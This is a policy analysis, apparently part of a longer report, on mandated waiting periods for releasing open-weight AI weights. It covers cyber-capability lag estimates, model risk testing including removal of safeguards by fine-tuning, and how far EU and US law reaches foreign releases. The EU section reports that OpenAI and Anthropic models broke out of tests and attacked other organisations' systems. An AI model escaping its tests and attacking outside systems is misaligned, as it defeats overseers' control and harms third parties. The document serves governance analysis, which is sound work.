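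Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In an analysis of 29 May 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Edwards and Emberson found that the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months. It puts the average gap at eight index points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took about eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so the conversion from points to months depends a good deal on which models one compares.

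CAISI found a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ran nine benchmarks covering cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics, and combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam scoring. The method treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. The probability that model i solves task j is

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)

where θᵢ is the model's ability, δⱼ is the task's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model has an even chance on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated the abilities that best fitted all the results and put them on a scale where 200 points roughly triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

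By contrast, DeepSeek's own results showed V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were both around two months old. Much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's came from the choice of tests. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Both scored above 90% on the mathematics contests, which left little room for a difference. CAISI's figure deserves more trust because CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and DeepSeek could not have trained on the unpublished ones.

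CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and in cyber ability to Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Measured from those dates, GLM-5.2 lagged by about six months overall and four months on cyber.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures only cyber skills, using two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier. AISI gives the network result less weight because it has few such simulations.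 It puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

These estimates conflict less than they seem to. CAISI and AISI both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. The eight-month figure is for V4 Pro, an earlier release that CAISI tested on much more than cyber security. Epoch's four-month figure is an average over several models. The choice of benchmark also matters over longer periods. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that every benchmark belongs to a particular era and that comparing all past models on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake.

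Country A, however, needs to know how long it will take for someone to publish weights as good as today's best model. The lag measured for past models is a fair guide to this only while progress is steady. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its figures cannot be used to predict whether open models will make the same jumps.

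Kimi K3 had not caught up by July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The strongest models could run code of their choosing on the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 could not do so in any. In the simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, although it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts.

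Estimates from the autumn vary more. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on GLM-5.3, the top open model on Epoch's cyber index. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind on 3 December.

On some tasks there may be no lag. The Israeli company A Security planted vulnerabilities in web applications built for the test, so that no model could have seen them in training. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them per run, more than any of five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. The comparison did not include Anthropic's models, so it does not cover all the leading closed models.

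Most of the general estimates fall between three and eight months. Country A's 180 days are in the middle of that range, so a comparable foreign model could plausibly arrive before or after the wait ends.

### The smaller of two delays

Suppose a developer in A has a model ready on day 0 and would publish the weights that day if the law allowed it. The mandate makes it wait S days. A comparable foreign model becomes downloadable on day L. People can use whichever arrives first, so the mandate delays public availability of that capability by

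D = min(S, L)

The developer waits S days whatever happens abroad. If S is longer than L, the last S − L days burden the developer and its customers without keeping the capability from anyone. The table below counts a month as 30 days and includes a 60-day review, the longest the proposed American AI Security Act would allow.

| Foreign model arrives after | Delay from the 180-day mandate | Days waited after the foreign release | Delay from a 60-day review | Days waited after the foreign release |
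|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 0 days | 180 | 0 days | 60 |
| 4 months | 120 days | 60 | 60 days | 0 |
| 8 months | 180 days | 0 | 60 days | 0 |

With a four-month lag, the foreign weights appear on day 120, when vetted customers in A have had 30 days to fine-tune the home model. Extending the mandate to a full year would not delay availability any further. The 60-day review would end before the foreign weights appear under either positive lag, but outside defenders could not use the model during it because the review comes before deployment. A's mandate gives them monitored access from the start, so its first 60 days would prepare more people than the 60-day review.

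An average lag also overstates the protection when lags vary between models, because the delay never exceeds S and a long lag on one model therefore cannot make up for a short lag on another. Suppose L is equally likely to be zero or eight months. The average lag is four months, which suggests a delay of 120 days under A's mandate. But the actual delay would be zero half the time and 180 days the other half, for an average of 90 days.

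The mandate's effect also depends on how far the home model is behind the frontier. The published lags are measured from the best closed model, and a company that releases its weights may be some way behind that. If the developer in A is two months behind the closed frontier and open models abroad are four months behind it, a comparable foreign model is two months away. The 180-day mandate would then delay the open release of that level of capability by only 60 days.

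### What the calculation assumes

Hardware requirements are a reason to doubt the assumption that models with equal benchmark scores are equally dangerous. Kimi K3's weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's listed setup for running it needs at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. On Mozilla's chart, the best open model that fits on one server scored about 10 points below the top, and the best that fits on a single chip scored about 23 points below. An attacker with little money would therefore have to wait longer than the headline lag suggests, but a state or a well-funded gang would not.

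A low price can offset a model's weaker capability. AISI estimated that one long attempt at attacking its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 Pro is less capable at these attacks, but someone could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5. When a single success is enough, a benchmark that reports average performance may understate the danger of a cheap model.

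The calculation also assumes that foreign developers progress independently of the home model, but they may benefit from it through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on another model's outputs. Many people in the industry believe Chinese laboratories have relied on distillation, though several of the laboratories deny it. The Decoder has suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 lags so far behind on cyber exploits. If distillation matters, A's mandate affects L as well as S. Opening an API on day 0 gives foreign developers outputs to learn from, and strict monitoring of that API could slow them down. Withholding the weights also stops foreign developers from building directly on the home model.

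Chip supply affects L in the same way. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* projects a possible lag of nine months if tighter limits on chips and distillation keep holding Chinese developers back. Raschka's 93 days, published about a week later, is evidence against this. But a nine-month lag would let A's whole 180 days count.

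Finally, the calculation assumes that foreign governments allow the weights to be released. Beijing's proposed export licences could lengthen L for Chinese models if they take effect, but they would not affect Mistral. Mistral says Chinese open models still rank above its Large 4 on Artificial Analysis's general index, so L would probably grow if the Chinese releases stopped. It would not become infinite, because a slower supplier protects A only until that supplier's own model arrives.

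### Inkling and a lag of zero

Neither Inkling nor the smaller Inkling-Small was at the frontier. When Thinking Machines decided whether to publish their weights, it asked whether doing so would add material risk beyond that of existing open models. This amounts to asking whether L was zero, and the company concluded that it was.

Thinking Machines based that conclusion on three kinds of test. Its own staff tested the models' knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and of offensive hacking, and whether the models could apply it. They also tried direct requests for harmful content, tasks in which the model used software tools, and harmful prompts paired with harmless lookalikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The results were similar to those of other open models.

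Four outside organisations then had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, FAR.AI tried to draw out weapons and hacking skills, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. They found no capability that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond what existing open models allowed. Where safeguards were relevant, they did not find Inkling's meaningfully weaker than those of existing open models.

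The third test matters most for open weights because it did not rely on the safeguards staying in place. Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and reran the weapons and hacking tests. The altered models gave no new help and stayed comparable to existing open models.

If these findings are right, a 180-day mandate would have held back Thinking Machines' release without delaying any dangerous capability. However, the company judged its own product, and its post gives conclusions without scores, so readers cannot see how close the comparisons were. Thinking Machines says it considered ease of access and found that neither model meaningfully broadened it, since models at least as strong were already downloadable. But people who can download a model that needs 64 chips may not have the hardware to run it, whereas Inkling-Small runs on a single high-end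 chip, according to Tom's Hardware.

This test can also fail when it is used repeatedly. If every developer compares its model only with what is already public, each can add a little capability, pass, and raise the baseline for the next. No single release looks dangerous, even if the models available after ten releases are much more dangerous than those available before the first. Thinking Machines partly guards against this by calling a passing result "important but not sufficient" and saying its approach must change as its models near the frontier. A mandate that exempts models that add no risk would need a similar safeguard, such as a capability limit that does not rise with each release.

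### A burden on home developers, or time for defenders

The case against national staging starts from the fact that A's open-weight developers are often not the leaders. On Raschka's figures, a mandate that held back Amazon's Ergo in December would probably have protected nobody, since Kimi K3.1 Pro was closer to the frontier and already available. Customers in A who wanted an open model would use the Chinese one. Williams (2026) warns in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* that America's strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper Chinese open models. A domestic waiting period would add to this competitive pressure.

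A mandate could also reduce safety by pushing more ordinary users towards models with weaker safeguards. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions at a much higher rate than the American models it tested.

AISI sees more value in the lag, which it describes as time for defenders with access to the closed models to prepare. Four months is a short time to repair old software, but it is enough to fix many of the flaws a new model finds. The lag is most useful after a jump like the one in April, when the open models are furthest behind.

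But most of that preparation time comes from the lag, not from any mandate. Anthropic does not publish the weights of its leading models, so a rule that delays the release of weights does not affect them. A mandate adds protection only when a developer in A reaches the frontier and then decides to publish its weights. Defenders would then keep the smaller of S and L as preparation time, instead of losing all of it at once. This situation is uncommon today, but it is when early release would do the most harm. A mandate that covered only models well ahead of existing open weights would therefore keep most of the benefit and spare developers like Thinking Machines the wait.

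Country A could also end the wait early once a comparable foreign model became downloadable. Under the assumptions above, defenders would lose nothing. But someone would have to decide what counts as comparable, and A could not rely on developers' own test results because developers have an interest in the answer. Independent testing also takes time. CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after GLM-5.2 was released.

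## How far European law reaches a release abroad

The EU AI Act imposes no waiting period between stages, so a developer that meets the Act's duties can publish a model's weights at any time. But the Act binds developers who release models from outside the Union, which makes it the main working example of the reach that country A would need. Its duties for model providers have applied since August 2025, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to fine providers. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), this year's amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but left the duties on model providers in force.

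### When a release abroad counts as European

Article 2 of the AI Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union market, wherever they are based. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks competently. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose, as a rule of thumb, if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of training) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Any leading open-weight model took far more computation than that to train.

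This first release in the Union must be part of a commercial activity, but the developer need not charge for the model, so releasing weights for free can count. The Commission's examples of placing on the market include opening an API, offering the model through a cloud service, and uploading it to a public hub for direct download on the Union market. When a developer uploads a model to someone else's hub, the provider is the developer rather than the hub.

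It is less clear when a page on an American hub is "on the Union market", since Europeans can open nearly all of them. The usual test in EU product law is whether an online seller targets customers in the Union, for example by delivering there, but a free download involves no delivery. The Commission assesses each case individually. Its guidelines don't bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A developer whose page doesn't mention Europe would therefore be unwise to assume that the upload isn't on the Union market.

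### What the provider owes

Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Under Article 54, a foreign provider must appoint its authorised representative before placing the model on the market. Appointing a representative gives the authorities someone to contact but does not bring any of the developer's money into the Union.

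Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties and from appointing a representative in the Union. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Commission therefore has no representative in the Union to contact about many open-weight releases from abroad, although a staging mandate would most need to control these releases.

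This exemption applies only if anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying, and the developer publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. The European Commission does not accept licences that allow only research, require permission above a certain number of users, or demand a separate commercial licence for particular uses. Mistral's licence for Large 4 seems to fail because it makes hosting companies negotiate separately. In *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, Kazeeva (2026) criticises the Act for exempting open-source systems without defining them precisely, which she thinks encourages "openish" releases. The Commission's guidelines partly address this criticism for models, but a court could read the Act differently.

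A provider loses the exemption for openly licensed models if its model carries systemic risk, which the Act defines as having capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The provider must then meet every obligation in Articles 53 and 54. Article 55 also requires it to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its infrastructure against attack.

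The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold of 10²⁵ floating-point operations of training compute, or of learning that it will. The provider can argue in the notification that the model is not among the most advanced, but it carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that safeguards make the model harmless, which is a sensible rule for open weights because users can train the safeguards out.

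Open models lag behind the frontier, which could complicate this classification. The Commission does not tie "most advanced" to a fixed level of capability, so the standard rises as models improve. A Chinese developer whose open model trails the frontier by six months could argue that the model does not qualify, even if it is more dangerous than any model people could download before. Training compute would count against the developer, but the Commission also considers benchmark scores.

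People who modify a model rarely take on these duties. The Commission treats them as providers only if the change is significant, which as a rule of thumb means it used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁵ FLOP. Removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does this and republishes the model would normally have none of these duties.

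### Leaving Europe out of the licence

A developer may try to avoid the Act by distancing its model from the European market, which Yew and colleagues list as an avoision strategy. Some commentators see the Act's rules on foreign providers as an attempt to stop developers from escaping it by relocating, but Yew and colleagues argue that similar opportunities remain.

If a developer supplies a model to a company outside the Union, and the company builds it into a product for sale in Europe, the European Commission would normally treat the developer as the model's provider once the product reaches the Union market. The developer can avoid this by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the Union, including use in products intended for Europe. The company selling the product then becomes the model's provider, and may struggle to meet its duties because it would have to summarise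 training data that it has probably never seen.

Meta's use policy for Llama 4, which it released in April 2025, withholds the licence from individuals living in the EU and from companies with their principal place of business there. But it lets Europeans use finished products that contain the model, so an American company could build a chatbot on Llama 4 and sell it in Germany without breaching the policy. Because the Commission expects developers to exclude such products too, Meta would probably still be the model's provider.

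Tencent went further with HunyuanVideo, a video-generating model from December 2024. Its licence does not apply in the EU, the United Kingdom or South Korea, and it forbids using the model or its output there. These terms are much closer to what the Commission asks for. Developers can have reasons other than the AI Act for such clauses, and Meta's complaints about Europe in 2024 were as much about data protection law as about the Act.

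Neither clause prevents anyone from downloading the weights. A hub can ask users where they live and block European internet addresses, but users can lie or connect through another country. A developer could sue people who break its licence if it found them and was willing to pay for the case. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open-weight models had been used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

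An exclusion clause also carries a legal risk for the developer. A licence that excludes Europeans is not free and open-source under the Commission's definition, because it does not let everyone use the model. If a court decided that the exclusion had failed and the model was on the Union market, the developer could not claim the open-source exemption. It would have to provide the documentation and appoint a representative, even for a model without systemic risk.

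The guidelines leave another gap because their rule on exclusions deals with companies that build the model into a product, not with private people who download only the weights. The rule also does not clearly cover someone in Europe who reposts an excluded model unchanged. The Act's definition of a provider does not fit that person well, since they did not develop the model.

### One upload, with and without the clause

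In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in country B with no office, staff or money in the Union trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uploads the weights to an American hub. The table shows who would have which obligations on the Commission's reading, assuming that the upload without a clause counts as placing the model on the Union market.

| | No exclusion clause | Clear exclusion clause |
|---|---|---|
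| The laboratory | Is the provider and owes the duties in Articles 53 to 55 | Probably owes nothing under the Act |
| The hub | Is not the provider | Is not the provider |
| A company selling a product built on the model in the EU | Owes any duties that apply to its product | Owes those and becomes the model's provider |
| A private user in the EU | Owes no provider's duties | Breaks the licence but owes no provider's duties |

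Without the clause, the Act clearly binds the laboratory but does not require it to wait before releasing the model. The Commission can demand documents, order changes and impose a fine. If the laboratory ignores it, the Commission's only direct leverage is over whatever the laboratory sells in Europe, such as a hosted version of the model. The Commission might also turn to the hub, which has separate duties under the EU's Digital Services Act. A smaller laboratory that trained its model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and used a fully open licence would be even harder to reach, because it would not need a representative.

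The clause lets the Commission reach the company that sells the product. That company will probably comply or drop the model, because it has customers and revenue in Europe. An attacker in Europe can download the same weights on the same day with or without the clause.

### The Commission's powers and their first use

The Commission can require information from model providers (Article 91), evaluate their models (Article 92) and demand corrective measures (Article 93). Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and that it is building secure test environments to examine models itself. A recall would work on a hosted model but would not remove copies of published weights.

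Article 101 allows fines on model providers of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's better-known maximum of 7% applies to prohibited practices. Below a turnover of €500 million, the €15 million limit is the higher one, so a laboratory with a turnover of €50 million could be fined 30% of it. That would be a serious threat if the Commission could collect the fine.

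The Commission has few people for this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. According to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*, the Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on models, was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and China's DeepSeek.

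The office first used its new powers within the month, when it sent formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests covered security, independent evaluation and how providers monitor models after release. The other, sent to companies that had not published training summaries, covered copyright and training data.

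Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said about ten companies had received safety requests and about 20 had received copyright requests. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and companies from China were among the recipients, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Mondaq reports that the copyright group alone included more than 30 companies, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* gives that figure for all the requests, which fits Virkkunen's account better.

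The requests to Chinese companies are the closest thing so far to a test of the Act's reach. There seems to be no public record of which companies received them or whether they answered. Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, a company that receives a simple request about an AI system need not answer it, but can be fined if its answer is misleading. If the same holds for models, a Chinese laboratory could have ignored its letter without penalty. The Commission would learn more about its reach if a Chinese developer with no European business refused to obey a formal decision.

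The Commission had found no breach and imposed no penalty by mid-October, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and no public decision against a model provider seems to have followed by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares (2026), for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, that she expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years.

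The Commission is also in a dispute over how early the Act applies. Its requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in which their models broke out of tests and attacked other organisations' systems. Some lawyers say the Act does not cover models still in testing. A Commission official replied that it applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. A developer could make the same argument about staged release, by giving its model to a few outside partners in America, calling this testing and denying that any regulated stage has begun.

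### Putting a staging duty on the same hook

A staging duty would add control over when the weights come out, which the Act lacks. The Act already requires a developer to notify the Commission soon after it knows that a model will cross the compute threshold, so the Commission may hear of the model well before its release. The Commission would then have time to arrange tests or check that the developer had a plan for each stage. However, a developer with no intention of entering the European market would have no reason to notify the Commission.

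The existing trigger, placing a model on the market, would need some redrafting because it happens only once for each model. If a developer opens an API to Europeans on day 0 and publishes the weights on day 10, the upload is not a new placing because the model was already on the market. A staging law would have to attach a duty to each wider form of access, including the upload. It would also have to state whether time spent on an API outside Europe counts towards the waiting period.

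The Commission might be able to delay a single release without a new law. If it evaluated a model already available through an API and found a serious systemic risk, it could try to stop the developer from publishing the weights by using its power to restrict the model. This hold would be temporary and based on evidence about one model, so it would not set a release schedule for every developer. It would also come too late if a developer's first release were the downloadable weights.

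A staging duty would make exclusion clauses more attractive. At present, a developer that excludes Europe from its licence mainly avoids documentation and testing. If European law also required a 180-day wait, a developer that excluded Europe could publish everywhere else on day 0.

The EU could respond by barring a developer from selling any service in the Union unless it kept the new model's weights unpublished worldwide until the waiting period ended. This would give a company with a large European business a strong incentive to comply, but it would not affect a laboratory that earns no money there. Other governments would probably object to the EU setting release dates for their own companies.

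### Do European rules spread worldwide?

The EU has often influenced companies far beyond its borders, which scholars call the Brussels effect. Companies that want European customers adopt the EU's standard, and many then apply it everywhere because running two versions costs more. If a staged-release mandate had this effect, developers would wait before publishing a model anywhere, and gaps in the law's territorial reach would matter less.

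*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out opposing views on whether the AI Act will spread this way. Christoph argues that it may not, because companies can divide compliance by market. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, companies rebuilt their data storage and processing, and then had little reason to keep a weaker system for other countries. With AI, the expensive part is the model, which can stay identical everywhere, so a provider can give European customers full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier general-purpose models, where the EU may eventually require changes to the model itself.

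Iradukunda, by contrast, argues that developers who signed the code of practice accompanying the Act would follow it worldwide, because its safety measures apply to the model rather than to individual products, and customising a model for each market is costly. Soares lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but Meta did not sign.

Each argument seems right about a different kind of duty. A developer that makes its model safer for Europe will probably ship the safer model everywhere, as Iradukunda expects. A training summary or a representative is easy to confine to Europe, as Christoph says. Release dates are also easy to set separately by region on paper, and Meta's and Tencent's licences already separate Europe from the rest of the world. But weights spread beyond the territory a licence covers, so if a developer publishes outside Europe on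 day 0, the European delay restricts only the people who obey it. A staging duty would therefore protect Europeans only if developers chose to delay everywhere, and they have little reason to when they can easily add a clause excluding Europe.

Other countries could still adopt the EU's rules in their own laws, but there is little sign of this yet for duties on developers. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. Sixteen had addressed at least three of the four areas studied (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required model developers to carry out evaluations, which is a weaker requirement than delaying a release.

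Even the EU may find it hard to enforce its rules against the leading developers. Leicht considers such enforcement politically fragile and thinks countries that attempt it would do better to govern how people use models. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

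## How far American law reaches a release abroad

The EU's AI Act binds foreign developers but doesn't make them wait before releasing a model. Several American proposals would make developers wait, but it is much less clear which foreign developers they would bind, and none of the compulsory proposals is law. So far the US government has stopped access to a model only through export controls, which the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June 2026.

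### The voluntary review

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (the American electronic intelligence agency) and the civilian cyber security agency CISA to develop classified tests of how well models can hack. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that these tests help define a "covered frontier model". The developer of such a model may give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.

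The order makes review voluntary and sets no penalty for declining it. A developer in California can decline, and so can its foreign affiliate or a Chinese laboratory. According to MacCarthy, open-weight models seem to be exempt from the review, though the administration has not published the detailed framework it reportedly finished in early August.

Some critics doubt that American companies can refuse in practice. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI reportedly accepted government approval rights over some of its customers, according to the National Law Review. In August five senators complained of opaque standards for judging a model's risk, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's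 office. Informal pressure of this kind can work on a company with American offices and government customers, but a laboratory abroad that gives its weights away has much less reason to care about it.

### Twenty-one days under S.5061

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a compulsory version, S.5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. The bill would require a provider to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including the weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing the model "into interstate or foreign commerce".

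The bill defines a frontier model as any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy, or public health or safety. A new board at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would develop the tests. The testing section has no separate rule for open-weight models, but the phrase "could be modified" fits them because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it.

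The NSA could not veto a release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the agency would only share guidance, which the developer could ignore. The bill has no provision for what happens if the NSA has not finished testing after 21 days. In effect, it sets a short waiting period but no standard of evidence for release.

It would also impose only one waiting period. A developer could open its API and publish the weights together on day 21. If it opened the API first, the model would already be in commerce, and publishing the weights six months later would not clearly start another 21 days. European law has the same gap. The NSA would at least have had the weights from the start, so it could have tested how the model behaves once its safeguards are trained out.

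The bill does not define "provider", and this matters most for releases abroad. If an American parent company trains a model and its affiliate in country B uploads the weights, the duty could fall on the affiliate for uploading them or on the parent for building and controlling the model. California's SB 53 treats affiliates as one company when it counts revenue, but the bill's testing section has no similar clause.

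An independent Chinese laboratory could also be a provider if Americans download its model. Such a laboratory would be very unlikely to comply, because it would have to give its weights to a foreign intelligence agency three weeks before releasing them to everyone else.

### Counting days after an upload

Anyone who breaks the 21-day rule would pay at least $100,000 for each day on which a model "controlled by that person" is available without the NSA's guidance. Suppose a developer publishes its weights on day 0, gives the NSA access the same day, and receives the guidance on day 21. The minimum fine would be

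21 × $100,000 = $2.1 million

In the earlier illustration, publishing 170 days early was worth $60 million to a developer. If that gain grows evenly with time, 21 days are worth about $7.4 million. The minimum fine would therefore not deter this developer, even if the developer were certain to pay it. A court could impose more, because the penalty clause has no upper limit.

Before suing, the Attorney General would have to notify the provider and allow seven days to fix the violation. The provider would do so by withdrawing the model from commerce and giving the NSA access to it, which is easy if the model is offered through an API. A developer could even launch early on purpose, wait for the notice, switch the model off, and presumably owe nothing.

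Once a developer has uploaded a model's weights, it is doubtful whether deleting the page counts as withdrawal, or whether the developer still "controls" the model. The fine depends on how a court interprets those two terms.

| How a court might read the bill | Days that count | Minimum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the developer's own page within seven days of the notice is a withdrawal | 0 | Nothing |
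| The developer loses control on the day it publishes | At most 1 | $100,000 |
| The developer keeps control, and the guidance arrives on day 21 | 21 | $2.1 million |
| The developer keeps control, and the guidance arrives on day 90 | 90 | $9 million |

The first two readings make the fine trivial for the one kind of release that no one can reverse. Under the others, the amount depends on how quickly the NSA gives the developer guidance, because the count stops only then and the bill sets no deadline. Congress could avoid these problems by fining publication itself, with either a large fixed penalty or a share of revenue.

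### The American AI Security Act

Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced this House bill in September and introduced it in November. MeriTalk reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules on which "covered foundation models" need a review. Developers would give the NSA the model and information on its training, safety tests and deployment plans before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

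Unlike S.5061, this bill would generally make deployment depend on carrying out the NSA's recommendations. The agency might recommend offering a model only through an API for a while, which would amount to a staging order for that model. But the developer could deploy the model if the government missed its deadline.

MeriTalk's account mentions no penalty and no special treatment of open weights or foreign developers, so Commerce's rules could matter as much as the statute. Commerce would need to specify whether publishing the weights of an already reviewed API model counts as a new release, and who owes a review when someone else fine-tunes downloaded weights and reposts them. If the original developer kept that duty, it would be responsible for changes it could neither see nor prevent.

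### Powers to block a release

Other proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model without imposing a fixed wait on every release. *The Frontier Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set up federal oversight of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties.

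The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The homeland security secretary could order a shutdown, according to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Rep. Ted Lieu. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* puts the maximum penalty at $20 million per violation. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control over it, so the duty, read literally and without an exemption, would stop covered developers from publishing a covered model's weights.

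Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that companies could challenge a block in federal court, and that the senators had not settled how much power the government would have. They had published no text by mid-September. Anthropic has circulated its own draft, which would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyber attack or loss of human control. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a block on releasing weights would affect it less than many of its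 competitors.

The power to block a release helps only if officials learn of the model before its weights are public. For open weights, that power would need a notification rule such as the one in S.5061.

Two older bills have clearer wording on foreign developers. Senator Josh Hawley's S.2938, introduced in 2025, says that "no person" may deploy an advanced system in interstate or foreign commerce without meeting the bill's requirements, with a penalty of at least $1 million a day for violations. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a bill in the U.S. Congress, covered models accessible to users in the United States and counted releasing an open-source model as deployment. Together, those two definitions would have covered a Chinese upload more plainly than S.5061 does. AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists the 2024 bill as defunct in its 2024 entry of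 the same name.

### The bills after the November elections

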